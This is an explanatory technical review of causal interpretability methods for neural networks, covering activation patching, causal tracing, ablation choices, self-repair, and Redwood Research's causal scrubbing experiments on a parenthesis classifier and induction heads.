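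The method is more useful when T is a response recorded in the world, where other influences also affect it. Suppose an engineer trains a network on the X-ray records. Since the mark improves predictions, a well-trained network will output 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and printing a mark on an image will raise its output by 0.2. The mark therefore affects the network's output, although it doesn't affect the doctor's decision. Running the four experiments with the doctor would reveal this difference, and if the network were trained on the results, 0.3 and 0.8, the mark would no longer improve its predictions. Causal feature learning can thus show where a network departs from the behaviour it was meant to imitate, but only if someone experiments on the doctor as well as the network.

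For an outcome such as the weather or a disease, we also have to specify what an intervention changes. Editing a scan doesn't affect the patient's disease unless somebody acts on the scan. In the El Niño study, the relevant intervention would be to change the wind itself rather than the map of it.

Chalupka and colleagues' method looks for changes to the pixels that would change a response. It does not find causal relations among the things in a picture, such as whether the presence of cars causes the presence of wheels. Lopez-Paz, Nishihara and colleagues (2016) address that separate question in *Discovering Causal Signals in Images* by looking for statistical traces of the direction of causation in collections of photographs, without any intervention.

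The distinction between causes in a model and causes in the world also matters for newer systems. *QCC-WM* (2026) groups detailed states into macro-variables inside a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will look after an action. It cautions that intervening in the model does not by itself guarantee that these variables correspond to real causes.

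## Replacing single activations inside a network

Researchers look for the internal steps between a network's input and its output by keeping the input fixed and replacing an activation partway through the calculation. According to Mueller and colleagues, the approach became widely known through *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), a study of gender bias in language models.

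### Direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis divides the effect of a cause according to the route it takes. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The part of the drug's effect on the disease that passes through the aspirin, the mediator, is indirect, and the rest is direct. In a network, the cause is a change to the input, and the mediator is a neuron or attention head.

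Vig and colleagues gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and measured y, the probability that the next word is "he" divided by the probability that it is "she". In their example these were 3.1% and 22.4%, so y was 0.14. After "The man said that", they were 31.5% and 2.4%, so y was 13.1. For a mediator z, the effects of changing "nurse" to "man" are

Total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1

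Direct effect = y(man, with z from nurse) / y(nurse) − 1

Indirect effect = y(nurse, with z from man) / y(nurse) − 1

To calculate the indirect effect, one runs the "man" sentence, saves z, and then runs the "nurse" sentence with the saved value in place of its own z. For the direct effect, one runs the "man" sentence but holds z at its value from the "nurse" sentence. The total effect in this example is about 93. The study averages such effects over many sentences.

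Direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. In the earlier example, the output is 1 if either of two copies of the input is 1. If one copy is the mediator, the total, direct and indirect effects are all 1, because either copy alone is enough to make the output 1. If the output is instead 1 only when both copies are 1, the direct and indirect effects are both 0, although the total effect is still 1. For attention heads, Vig and colleagues found that the two effects roughly added up to the total.

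The effects were concentrated in a small part of the network. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and on sentences with an ambiguous "he" or "she", replacing the outputs of the attention calculations in ten heads had as much effect as replacing them in all 144. For prompts about professions, replacing the 4% of neurons with the largest individual effects had as much effect as replacing all the neurons. More than half of that 4% were in the word vectors and the first layer.

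The neurons' individual effects added up to 4.0, but replacing all of them at once had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues describe this as synergy between neurons. Some of it may arise because the effect is measured as a ratio. If ten neurons each raise y by 50%, their separate effects add up to 5, but together they multiply y by 1.5¹⁰, an effect of about 57, even though they don't interact on a logarithmic scale. But Vig and colleagues report that their findings held for several other measures, so compounding may not be the whole explanation.

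Their measure also combines stereotypes with ordinary grammar. A model with no stereotype about nurses would have y = 1 for "nurse" but could still have y = 13.1 for "man", since "he" is the correct pronoun, which would give a total effect of about 12. A neuron with a large indirect effect therefore carries information about gender, but it need not be the source of the stereotype.

### Patching one pair of prompts

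Most later work performs the same operation under the name of activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard procedure, which takes three runs:

1. Run the network on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
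3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with its value from the clean run.

The usual measure is the logit difference. Logits are the scores that the network converts into probabilities, and the difference here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Researchers then normalise it:

Score = (patched difference − corrupted difference) / (clean difference − corrupted difference)

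A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean result. With invented logits, the calculation looks like this:

| Run | Paris | Rome | Difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 10 | 14 | −4 | 0 |
| Component A patched | 13 | 11 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Component B patched | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |

Patching A raised the logit of the right answer, but patching B only lowered the logit of the wrong answer, which could happen if the patch damaged the network. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn about this and recommend checking the two logits separately. Researchers normally repeat the third run for every layer, head or position of interest, and for many pairs of prompts.

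Patching can only detect components that behave differently on the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts will find components that distinguish the two politicians, but not a component that makes the network answer with a country, since that component does the same thing on both prompts. One could find where the network represents the language of a prompt by patching between English and Italian versions of the same sentence.

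### Restoring and corrupting

The procedure above tests sufficiency, since it restores a clean activation in a corrupted run. Putting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests necessity. The two tests can disagree when components form a chain, as well as in the two-unit examples given earlier.

Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a small network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Corrupting either the head or the neuron in a clean run removes the answer. In a corrupted run, restoring the neuron brings the answer back, but restoring the head doesn't, because "Peace" is still missing. Restoration therefore finds the later component, where both words are already combined, but misses the head that supplied one of them.

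A null result from restoration is therefore easy to misread. In the Nobel example, the head carries relevant information, but not enough to change the output. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these techniques for non-experts, overlooks such cases when it says that if a patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was elsewhere.

### Causal tracing and path patching

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used restoration to look for where a language model recalls facts. Their method, causal tracing, corrupts the input by adding random noise to the word vectors of the subject, such as "Space Needle" in "The Space Needle is in downtown". It then restores clean activations and measures how much the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

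Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this seemed to come from the MLPs, whose effect at that token peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They hypothesised that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject at the last token of its name, and that later attention heads carry this information to the end of the prompt.

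Patching a component normally affects everything downstream of it. Path patching changes only what one chosen later component receives from it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes this as extending patching from components to the connections between them. Suppose patching A changes the output C, and component B receives input from A. A might affect C only through B, or it might affect C directly while B merely amplifies the signal. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases. Patching just the direct connection from A to C changes C only in the second case.

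### What to put in the activation's place

The main kinds of ablation differ in the value they substitute for an activation. Zero ablation uses zero, and mean ablation uses the activation's average over a dataset. Resampling ablation uses the activation's value on a randomly drawn input. Optimal ablation uses the constant that minimizes the network's average loss.

These can give very different results even in a trivial case. Suppose a unit outputs 9 on half of the inputs and 11 on the other half, and the network's prediction equals the unit's output. The prediction is always correct, and the loss is the squared error.

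| Ablation | Replacement | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 101 |
| Mean | 10 | 1 |
| Resampling | 9 or 11 at random | 2 |
| Optimal | 10 | 1 |

Zero ablation makes the unit look very important because it removes the constant 10 along with the information. Resampling gives twice the loss of mean ablation because a value from another input carries false information about the current one, whereas the mean carries none. The mean is the optimal constant in this example but may not be in a network that responds nonlinearly. The mean can also be a value the unit never takes, as it is here. Causal scrubbing uses resampling, for reasons the next section explains.

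Zhang and Nanda tested how much such choices matter for patching real language models. They compared noise with swapping the subject for a similar one, as in the Eiffel Tower example. In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the MLPs' effects around layer 16. With swaps, the peak was a fifth to a half as high and hardly stood out. Patching several neighbouring layers at once, as Meng and colleagues did with MLPs, produced peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the layers' separate effects.

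Their second test was a task in which GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Earlier researchers had mapped the attention heads involved, including the name movers, which attend to a name and copy it to the output. On ordinary prompts, the name movers gave "Mary" an average of 58% of their attention. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John", these heads attended almost equally to "Mary" (26%) and "John" (21%). When they instead replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads worked normally and attended to "John". The noise had therefore disrupted how the heads work, as well as removing information. It also made another head, which helps on ordinary prompts, look harmful.

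The results also depended on which word was corrupted. Corrupting the second "John" missed most of the three name movers, but corrupting the first two names revealed all three with almost every technique.

Measuring effects by probability can hide components that work against the right answer. After the swap, the average probability of "Mary" was only 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda detected one such head using the logit difference but not using probability. The choice of measure also changed where facts appeared to be located. With swaps, the effects at the last token of a subject's name were 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

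Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps and logit differences, and note that noise does not always give the sharper result. Their findings suggest that the original experiments made factual recall look more precisely located than it is, but don't refute the hypothesis that middle-layer MLPs recall facts.

### Finding a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues also tested their hypothesis by rewriting facts. Their method, ROME, changes the weights of a single MLP so that the model outputs, for example, that the Space Needle is in Paris. The edits worked well, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the middle layers store facts.

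Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether editing a fact works best at the layers where causal tracing locates it. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at nine layers and how well an edit succeeded at the same layers. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success. Adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

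These percentages partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more to explain, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Even in an editing task designed to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, with the same noise in the input, tracing added only about 3 points.

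Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information gathered at other layers. This is plausible because each layer adds its output to a running total. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can change the answer, but not that it supplied the original one. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact. If so, a successful edit at one of them is weak evidence of where the fact was stored before.

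Causal tracing may still correctly identify which activations carry a fact during a run. Hase and colleagues also accept that causal tracing helped identify the last token of the subject's name as a good position for edits. Their results show that finding the best layer for changing a behaviour requires a separate experiment.

### Self-repair and counterweights

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant if others compensate. In the task with John and Mary, researchers found that when they ablated a name mover, a backup head made up for some of the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later components made up for about 70% of what an ablation removed. At that rate, ablating a head that adds 1.0 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.3. This correctly measures the ablation's effect on the output but greatly understates the head's contribution.

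Researchers call this self-repair, which suggests that the network responds to the damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose that the compensating components are usually "counterweights", which oppose the signal all the time. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit difference and a later component always subtracts 0.7 times whatever the head adds, so that together they contribute 0.3. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit difference falls by 0.3, just as it would if an inactive backup component had switched on and added 0.7.

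Removing half of the signal can tell these explanations apart. With a counterweight, the joint contribution falls from 0.3 to 0.15. With a backup that switches on only when the signal is nearly gone, it falls from 1.0 to 0.5. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu therefore varied the signal by degrees, in a task where four language models judge statements true or false. Each statement had a partner of the opposite kind, such as the same sentence with a false ending. They defined the dose of a replacement value v as

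λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

where a is the component's natural activation and m is the midpoint between its activations on the two statements. A dose of 1 leaves the component alone, 0 removes the distinction between true and false, and −1 gives it the partner's value.

In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. As the researchers changed the dose in these neurons, they measured the contributions of 81 later neurons and other directions in the models' activations. They fitted a straight line to each:

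contribution = own + γλ

A counterweight has a negative γ, so it supports the verdict more, or opposes it less, as the signal weakens. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81, and negative for 52 of those. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each direction's range, which is good evidence against a sudden switch in most of these cases, although other gradual curves might fit as well.

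The formula also shows that a standard ablation can affect the two statements in a pair very differently. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner, so m is 4.5. Setting the activation to zero is then a dose of −9 for the true statement and +9 for the false one. Zero ablation therefore reverses the signal on the true statement and exaggerates it on the false one, both times to nine times its natural size, rather than removing it.

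Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that a standing opposition explains self-repair in general, which seems too strong a claim for evidence mainly from one task. They chose the 81 directions because their weights favour or suppress words connected with truth, so the proportion of counterweights may not be typical. On the John and Mary task, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the account, and all seven were counterweights. So some of the reported backups were probably active all along, but others may have been dormant.

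### What one effect leaves open

If replacing a component's activation changes the output, the component affects the output on those inputs, given that replacement and that measure. The experiment does not show what the component computes. Suppose patching an activation from the Eiffel Tower prompt changes "Rome" to "Paris". The activation might represent the city, or it might represent the tower, and later layers might then compute the tower's location. Patching the same activation into a question about who built the Colosseum could distinguish these possibilities. The answer should change if the activation represents the tower, but not if it represents only the city.

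A list of components with large effects can also be incomplete, even if their joint effect matches the whole. Suppose one head adds 6 to the logit difference, another adds 4 and a third subtracts 4. The total is 6, so an explanation that includes only the first head appears to recover 100% of the effect while omitting two heads that matter. The same could be true of the ten heads that matched the effect of all 144 in the gender study, because many of the remaining heads reduced the effect. Comparing the network's whole output distribution instead of a single logit difference penalises deviations in either direction, but it also picks up changes unrelated to the task. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the problem unsolved.

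## How causal scrubbing tests a whole hypothesis

An explanation of how a network performs a task usually combines many claims about which components matter, what information they carry and which connections make no difference. Patching tests such claims one at a time. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, tests them all in one experiment. The method replaces an activation with one from another input wherever the explanation implies that the swap should not matter. It makes all these swaps in the same run, then measures the network's performance. If the explanation is right, performance should hardly change.

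### The three parts of a hypothesis

Researchers first write their explanation in a fixed format with three parts, G, I and c. G is a graph of the network's computation, with a node for each calculation and an arrow wherever one calculation uses the result of another. Its last node computes the loss, so G's inputs include the correct label. I is the interpretation, a simpler graph of the steps the network supposedly carries out. The correspondence c assigns each node of I to a different node of G, and wherever I has an arrow between two nodes, G must have one between their counterparts. Any part of G without a counterpart in I is unimportant according to the hypothesis.

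*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer write-up of the same work by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, illustrates this with a network that takes three numbers and outputs true or false. Nodes A, B and C each receive all three numbers, and D combines their results. According to the hypothesis, A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, B checks whether the second does, D checks whether at least one of those two does, and the third number and node C are unimportant.

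The method tests only whether A's activations are interchangeable among inputs with the same answer to whether the first number exceeds 3. The correspondence does not specify which activation goes with which answer. It could be 0.7 for yes and −2 for no, or the other way round. Chan and colleagues accept that showing interchangeability is weaker than showing that A represents the answer. They think it is enough for a meaningful test, but not enough to eliminate every wrong hypothesis.

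A hypothesis is more specific when its interpretation I divides the computation into smaller steps. If the interpretation has a single node for "sort this list", a network could pass with any sorting method. A comment on *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* points out that if the interpretation breaks quicksort into several nodes and the network uses merge sort, the swaps should damage the network's performance.

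### Rewriting the network's graph

Researchers may redraw G in any way that preserves its output on every input in the dataset. They can split the residual stream into separate terms or combine many terms into one. If two later nodes use the same result, researchers can copy the node that produces it and give each copy its own counterpart in I.

Researchers can also split an activation into a predicted value and an error. Suppose a researcher thinks an activation is ten times a proportion p. On an input where p is 0.5 and the activation is 5.3, the prediction is 5 and the error is 0.3. If only the prediction matters, the network should do equally well with the error from another input. That error might be −0.4, which would change the activation from 5.3 to 4.6.

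With such rewrites, Chan and colleagues could express every hypothesis they wanted to test. But they also consider the freedom to rewrite one of the biggest theoretical problems with their approach, because very different graphs can compute the same function.

### One run, step by step

Consider the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4). Both first numbers exceed 3, so if the hypothesis is right, we can run the network on (5, 6, 7) with A's activation from (8, 0, 4) and expect the same performance. C is unimportant, so its activation can come from any input at all. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows. It starts at the output and works backwards, and a single run could go like this:

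1. Draw a reference input, say (5, 6, 7), with the label "true".
2. At least one of its first two numbers exceeds 3. Draw another input of which this is also true, say (1, 9, 2), to determine what D should receive.
3. In (1, 9, 2), the first number does not exceed 3. For A, draw another input whose first number doesn't, say (2, 7, 5). Only the first number matters to A, so keep the 2 and take the other two numbers from a random input such as (6, 4, 1). Run A on (2, 4, 1).
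4. In (1, 9, 2), the second number exceeds 3. For B, draw another input whose second number does, say (8, 4, 3). Keep the 4, take the rest from a random input such as (3, 0, 9), and run B on (3, 4, 9).
5. Run C on a random input such as (0, 2, 8).
6. Run D on these three results and compute the loss against the label "true".

If the hypothesis is right, A's result means "no" and B's means "yes", so D should still output "true", even though the network never received any of the numbers in (5, 6, 7). The scrubbed loss is the average loss over many such runs, and the test compares it with the network's normal loss. This comparison doesn't use the interpretation's output, whereas an interchange intervention would compare the network's output with the algorithm's.

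In step 3, the two numbers that A should ignore came from the same random input. Chan and colleagues use one random input for all the unimportant values entering a node, and sample a separate one for each node. If they sampled separately for every unimportant value, the result would depend on how finely they divided the graph, because an attention layer with eight heads can be treated as one node or eight.

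### Turning the graph into a tree

In a normal run, A and B read the same three numbers. To give them different inputs, the algorithm treats the graph as a tree in which every path from input to output has its own copy of the input and of the nodes along the way. If two later nodes use the same attention head, the tree contains two copies of that head, which can run on different inputs. When all the copies of the input are the same, the tree computes exactly what the network does.

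Testing one hypothesis in the experiments below mixed up to 51 inputs in a single run. The number of copies can become very large in deeper graphs. Ten layers of two nodes each, with every node feeding both nodes in the next layer, already produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths.

### The most random test that the hypothesis allows

Chan and colleagues prove that scrubbing preserves how often each node of the interpretation receives each combination of values. In the example, D gets "no" from A and "yes" from B exactly as often as it would on ordinary inputs, because the draws for A and B must both agree with the same input, (1, 9, 2). They also prove that scrubbing chooses the copied inputs in the most random way that preserves these frequencies, meaning the way with maximum entropy.

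Suppose the data contain whole numbers from 0 to 9 and the first two are always equal. The network then normally receives ten different pairs. Under scrubbing, A's number and B's number still fall on the same side of the threshold, but they can differ, as with 4 and 9. Six digits exceed 3 and four do not, so there are 6 × 6 + 4 × 4 = 52 possible pairs. If the network's performance depends on the two numbers being equal, the scrubbed loss should differ from the original loss.

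The proof goes back through the tree one node at a time. Let y be a node's output, x its inputs, and z the values on the other branches at that stage. Then

H(x, z) = H(y, z) + H(x) − H(y) − M

where H is entropy and M is the information that x and z share beyond what y already reveals. The previous step of the proof made H(y, z) as large as possible, and H(x) and H(y) are fixed because scrubbing preserves what each node receives. M can't be negative. The algorithm draws x on the basis of y alone, so M is zero and H(x, z) is as large as it can be.

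The test therefore randomises everything the hypothesis leaves free. But its result is an average, and some swaps can improve the network's performance, so false hypotheses sometimes pass.

### Loss recovered

To turn the scrubbed loss into a score, Chan and colleagues place it on a scale between two other losses:

Loss recovered = 1 − (scrubbed loss − normal loss) / (shuffled loss − normal loss)

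The shuffled loss is the network's loss on shuffled labels, which are unrelated to its answers. A score of 100% means that scrubbing left the loss unchanged, and 0% means that scrubbing raised it to the shuffled loss. The score can also be negative or exceed 100%, so it isn't really a proportion.

Shuffling the labels leaves the network as confident as before but now often wrong, so the shuffled loss is higher than the loss from predicting based only on how common each answer is. Chan and colleagues chose this baseline because they want to explain why the network guesses as it does, and the hypothesis that inputs and outputs are unrelated should score zero.

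Causal scrubbing compares average losses rather than individual outputs because a hypothesis would otherwise also have to account for noise. Even a network with random weights would then need a full explanation. The disadvantage is that a scrubbed network can make quite different mistakes from the original and still score 100%.

### Why resample?

Whether to replace an activation with zero, an average or its value on another input depends on what "unimportant" means. Researchers usually mean that the activation carries no information relevant to the task, although later layers may need it to stay in its usual range. This is a weaker claim than saying the network doesn't use the activation at all, which would mean it could be replaced with an enormous number without effect. In practice, that would ruin the network's output. An activation from a random other input fits the weaker meaning well,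 since it has all the usual properties except a connection with the current answer.

Zero and mean ablation instead test the effect of removing a component, which Chan and colleagues regard as studying a slightly different network. The resulting unnatural activations can have arbitrary effects on performance. Suppose an irrelevant component happens to raise a network's estimate of some quantity when the component's activation is exactly average. Mean ablation then makes the component look useful on cases where the estimates are usually too high, because it worsens them, but it improves the estimates on cases where they are usually too low.

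Chan and colleagues' other example is a network with three modules, M1, M2 and M3. It was trained with dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random during training. The network normally computes its answer from M1 and M2, but if M2 is off it uses M3 instead and does almost as well. Setting M2 to zero has the same effect as dropout, so performance hardly changes and M2 looks unimportant. Mean ablation gives the same result if M2's average is zero. Resampling replaces M2's value with a normal one from a different input. The network uses that value, so performance falls. Chan and colleagues call this example somewhat unrealistic, but a dormant backup head would cause the same problem.

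The case for resampling seems strong for one activation at a time but is weaker when a run combines many, because the combination may be unnatural even if each activation is natural. In the run above, D received results from three different inputs. Chan and colleagues want the combination to remain "somewhat reasonable" and say they aren't sure which of the usual correlations matter. A low score could therefore mean that the hypothesis omits something the network uses on real inputs, or that the network performs badly on unnatural combinations.

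### Experiment 1: balanced parentheses

The team first tested an explanation they had already worked out by other means, of how a small transformer judges whether a sequence of up to 40 parentheses is balanced (for example, "(())" but not "())("). The transformer has three layers with two attention heads each. The test used random sequences, about 26% of which were balanced. The network classified 99.99% of them correctly, with a loss of 0.0003. Shuffling the labels raised the loss to 4.30.

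Under the proposed explanation, the network computes the proportion of open parentheses in every stretch from some position to the end of the sequence. This proportion must be exactly one half for the whole sequence (the count test) and no more than one half for any stretch (the horizon test). The sequence "())(" passes the count test but fails the horizon test, because the stretch containing only its last parenthesis is entirely open.

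In the network, one head in the first layer supposedly computes these proportions. Two count heads, one in the second layer and one in the third, pass on the result of the count test. The other head in the third layer, the horizon head, passes on the result of the horizon test.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count heads and horizon head do their tests | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
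| Count heads also check that the first parenthesis is open | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The same, plus how the count heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| The same, plus how the horizon head gets its information | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Both of these additions | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

The improvement from 88% to 93% came from sequences such as ")(()", which have equal numbers of open and closed parentheses but start with a closed one. The count heads treat these sequences as unbalanced, so swapping in their activations from one of them had damaged the network's answers on balanced sequences. Once the hypothesis ruled out these swaps, the loss on balanced sequences fell from 1.31 to 0.65. Chan and colleagues note that nobody could have told from the 88% alone that the hypothesis was missing something.

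The researchers then added to the hypothesis that the count heads use only whether the first parenthesis is open and what the first-layer head has computed at that position. The score fell to 88%. When they replaced the first-layer head's output on these paths with its output on a random sequence, the score was still 84%, so identifying what this head contributes had raised the score by only four points.

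They also tested how the head encodes the proportion. It adds nearly opposite vectors for open and closed parentheses, so its output should move along a straight line as the proportion changes. When they replaced the output with the predicted point on this line plus the error from another sequence, the score stayed at 88%. That supports their account of the encoding, but not very strongly, because even a completely random output would have lowered the score by only four points.

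The hypothesis explained the horizon head less well. Chan and colleagues drew the head's input at each position from a different sequence that had the same horizon test result at that position. They recovered only 77% of the loss, and the loss on balanced sequences was 3.61. The head outputs "unbalanced" if any position contains a sign of failure, and some positions that pass the horizon test still contain one. If 2% of them did, 40 draws would have a 55% chance of including at least one.

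Part of the cause was that the first-layer head also attends somewhat to the parentheses before the position in question. Adjusting the proportions for this raised the score to 84%. Making the hypothesis more specific, by drawing several parts of each position's input from different sequences, also raised the score from 77% to 84%. Chan and colleagues rejected this second gain as unjustified because the mixing diluted the stray signs of failure.

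With both additions, the loss was 1.22, close to the sum of 0.53 and 0.68, and the score was 72%. The hypothesis probably omits a path through the remaining second-layer head. The team had some evidence that this head detects certain horizon failures and passes this information to the first parenthesis's position, where a count head reads it. This would fit an earlier observation that the third-layer count head pushed towards "unbalanced" on about half of the sequences that failed only the horizon test.

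The scale is very generous, so a score of 72% doesn't mean that the hypothesis explains most of the behaviour. Someone who never looked at the sequences and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have a loss of about 0.57, which the formula converts to a score of 87%. The scrubbed network scores lower because it stays very confident, and confident mistakes raise the loss a great deal. Its accuracy is 82%, which is better than the 74% from always answering "unbalanced". So the hypothesis does capture something real, and the percentages are useful for comparing versions of it, but they don't show how complete any version is. Buck Shlegeris, a member of the team, wrote some months later in a comment on Redwood Research's post that it had been a substantial mistake to think the meaning of "loss explained" was clear.

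### Experiment 2: induction

The second experiment tested other researchers' explanation of induction, a language model's use of repetition in a text. Suppose the name "Dursley" has occurred once and the model reads it as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". When "D" and "urs" occur again, "ley" is a good prediction.

An attention head computes its weights by comparing a query at the current position with a key at each position it can attend to, and the information it copies is called the value. In the standard account, a previous-token head in the first layer marks each position with the token before it, so the position of "ley" is marked "urs". When "urs" occurs again, an induction head in the second layer forms a query for positions marked "urs", attends to "ley" and copies it to the output. If this account is right, the induction head's queries and values should depend only on the tokens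 at their own positions, and its keys only on the previous-token head.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports the test on a model with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. The team identified two induction heads and measured the loss only after tokens for which repetition tends to be a good guide to the next token. On their scale, which differs from the one in the parenthesis experiment, 0% is the loss when both induction heads run on an unrelated text (0.213), and 100% is the normal loss (0.160).

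| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Average attention of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads left intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Three of those heads simplified | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

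The standard account recovered only 35%. The team asked some of the researchers who had written about induction heads to guess this number, and their guesses were roughly right, so they probably never thought the account was complete.

The first revision allowed for the other heads in the first layer. Many of them attend partly to the current token, which changes its vector in a predictable way, and the induction heads may have learned to work with the changed vectors. The team let this information through but took the first-layer attention patterns from the unrelated text, so the induction heads couldn't use the way attention varies with context. The score rose to 62%, and the revised hypothesis almost fully explained the values.

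Next, they let the queries and keys depend on the last three tokens at each position instead of only one, which raised the score to 76%. In the Dursley example, both "D" and "urs" match, and the induction heads apparently respond more reliably when several tokens match. The team also tried other sets of positions, and the last three tokens were the smallest set that gave nearly the whole improvement.

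They then noticed that three heads in the first layer attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Swapping in an attention pattern from an unrelated text makes these heads attend to the wrong places. Exempting them and the previous-token head from swaps gave the highest score in the table, 91%. The team were still dissatisfied, because a hypothesis can always score better by forbidding more swaps, and this one did not explain what the four heads were doing.

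Their next revision supplied one for the three heads that attend to copies. In the first layer, every copy of a token supplies the same value, so attending to an earlier copy gives the same result as attending to the current token. The team therefore split each head's output into two parts, the output it would give if it attended only to the current token and an error. They took the error from the unrelated text. They used this split for the queries and went back to the three-token version for the keys. This much more specific hypothesis scored 86%, five points lower than before.

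The last revision addressed the previous-token head, which doesn't always attend to the previous token. In "I've", for example, it skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I". The team listed some conditions under which the head behaves unusually, such as after a quotation mark or after "a" or "an". They then took its attention at each position only from texts where that position was in the same category, usual or unusual. This added three points, although they describe the rule as clearly somewhat wrong.

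In every row, the combined score is within two percentage points of the product of the three separate scores. For the standard account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36. This is what we would expect if each wrong claim removed a certain share of the induction heads' benefit, regardless of the others. The combined test is much harder to pass than the separate ones. Someone who had tested only the keys and the values, which scored 79% and 90%, might have thought the standard account was nearly right.

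The 86% result supports a narrower claim than the parenthesis results do. The interpretation graph was a copy of the network's own graph with the unimportant arrows removed, and its nodes did not stand for simple features such as "passes the count test". The experiments therefore show which paths carry the information that induction needs, but not what the heads compute from it. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for testing this narrower kind of claim, that a behaviour depends only on a given set of paths, and used it to study induction heads again.

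## Where causal scrubbing fails and how far it has been adopted

Nobody has a complete explanation of the parenthesis classifier or the induction heads, so the experiments on them can't show how reliably causal scrubbing separates true hypotheses from false ones. In *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) tested the method on small programs they had written, so they knew what every step computed.

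One program adds four digits in a fixed order, ((x₀ + x₁) + x₂) + x₃, and the hypotheses were the 24 possible orders. Suppose the hypothesis is that the first step adds x₀ and x₂. That sum is 10 for both 4, 9, 6, 1 and 3, 2, 7, 5, so the test may swap the first step's result between these inputs. But the first step adds x₀ and x₁, so the swap replaces 13 with 5 for the first input and changes the final answer from 20 to 12.

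The scrubbed loss was 0 for the true order and rose as hypotheses got more of the steps wrong. Exchanging the first two digits, which makes no difference to the program's first step, left the loss at 0. Shuffled labels gave a loss of 68.2.

However, the test was easy because this program never makes a mistake. No swap can improve its answers, and every harmful swap raises the loss.

### Cancellation

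Another program makes mistakes. It receives three digits and a fourth number, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The right answer is the sum of all four, but the program always adds 2 too many, so its average absolute error is 2. A false hypothesis says that the fourth number doesn't matter. Causal scrubbing then draws that number from a random input, with four equally likely results:

| True fourth number | Number swapped in | Error |
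|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 |

The average is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Scheurer and colleagues call this cancellation, because the swaps improve some answers exactly as much as they worsen others.

A different measure of error would not help much here. With squared errors, the loss rises from 4 to 6, so the problem is visible. But shuffled labels would give a loss of about 55.5, so the false hypothesis would still recover 96% of the loss.

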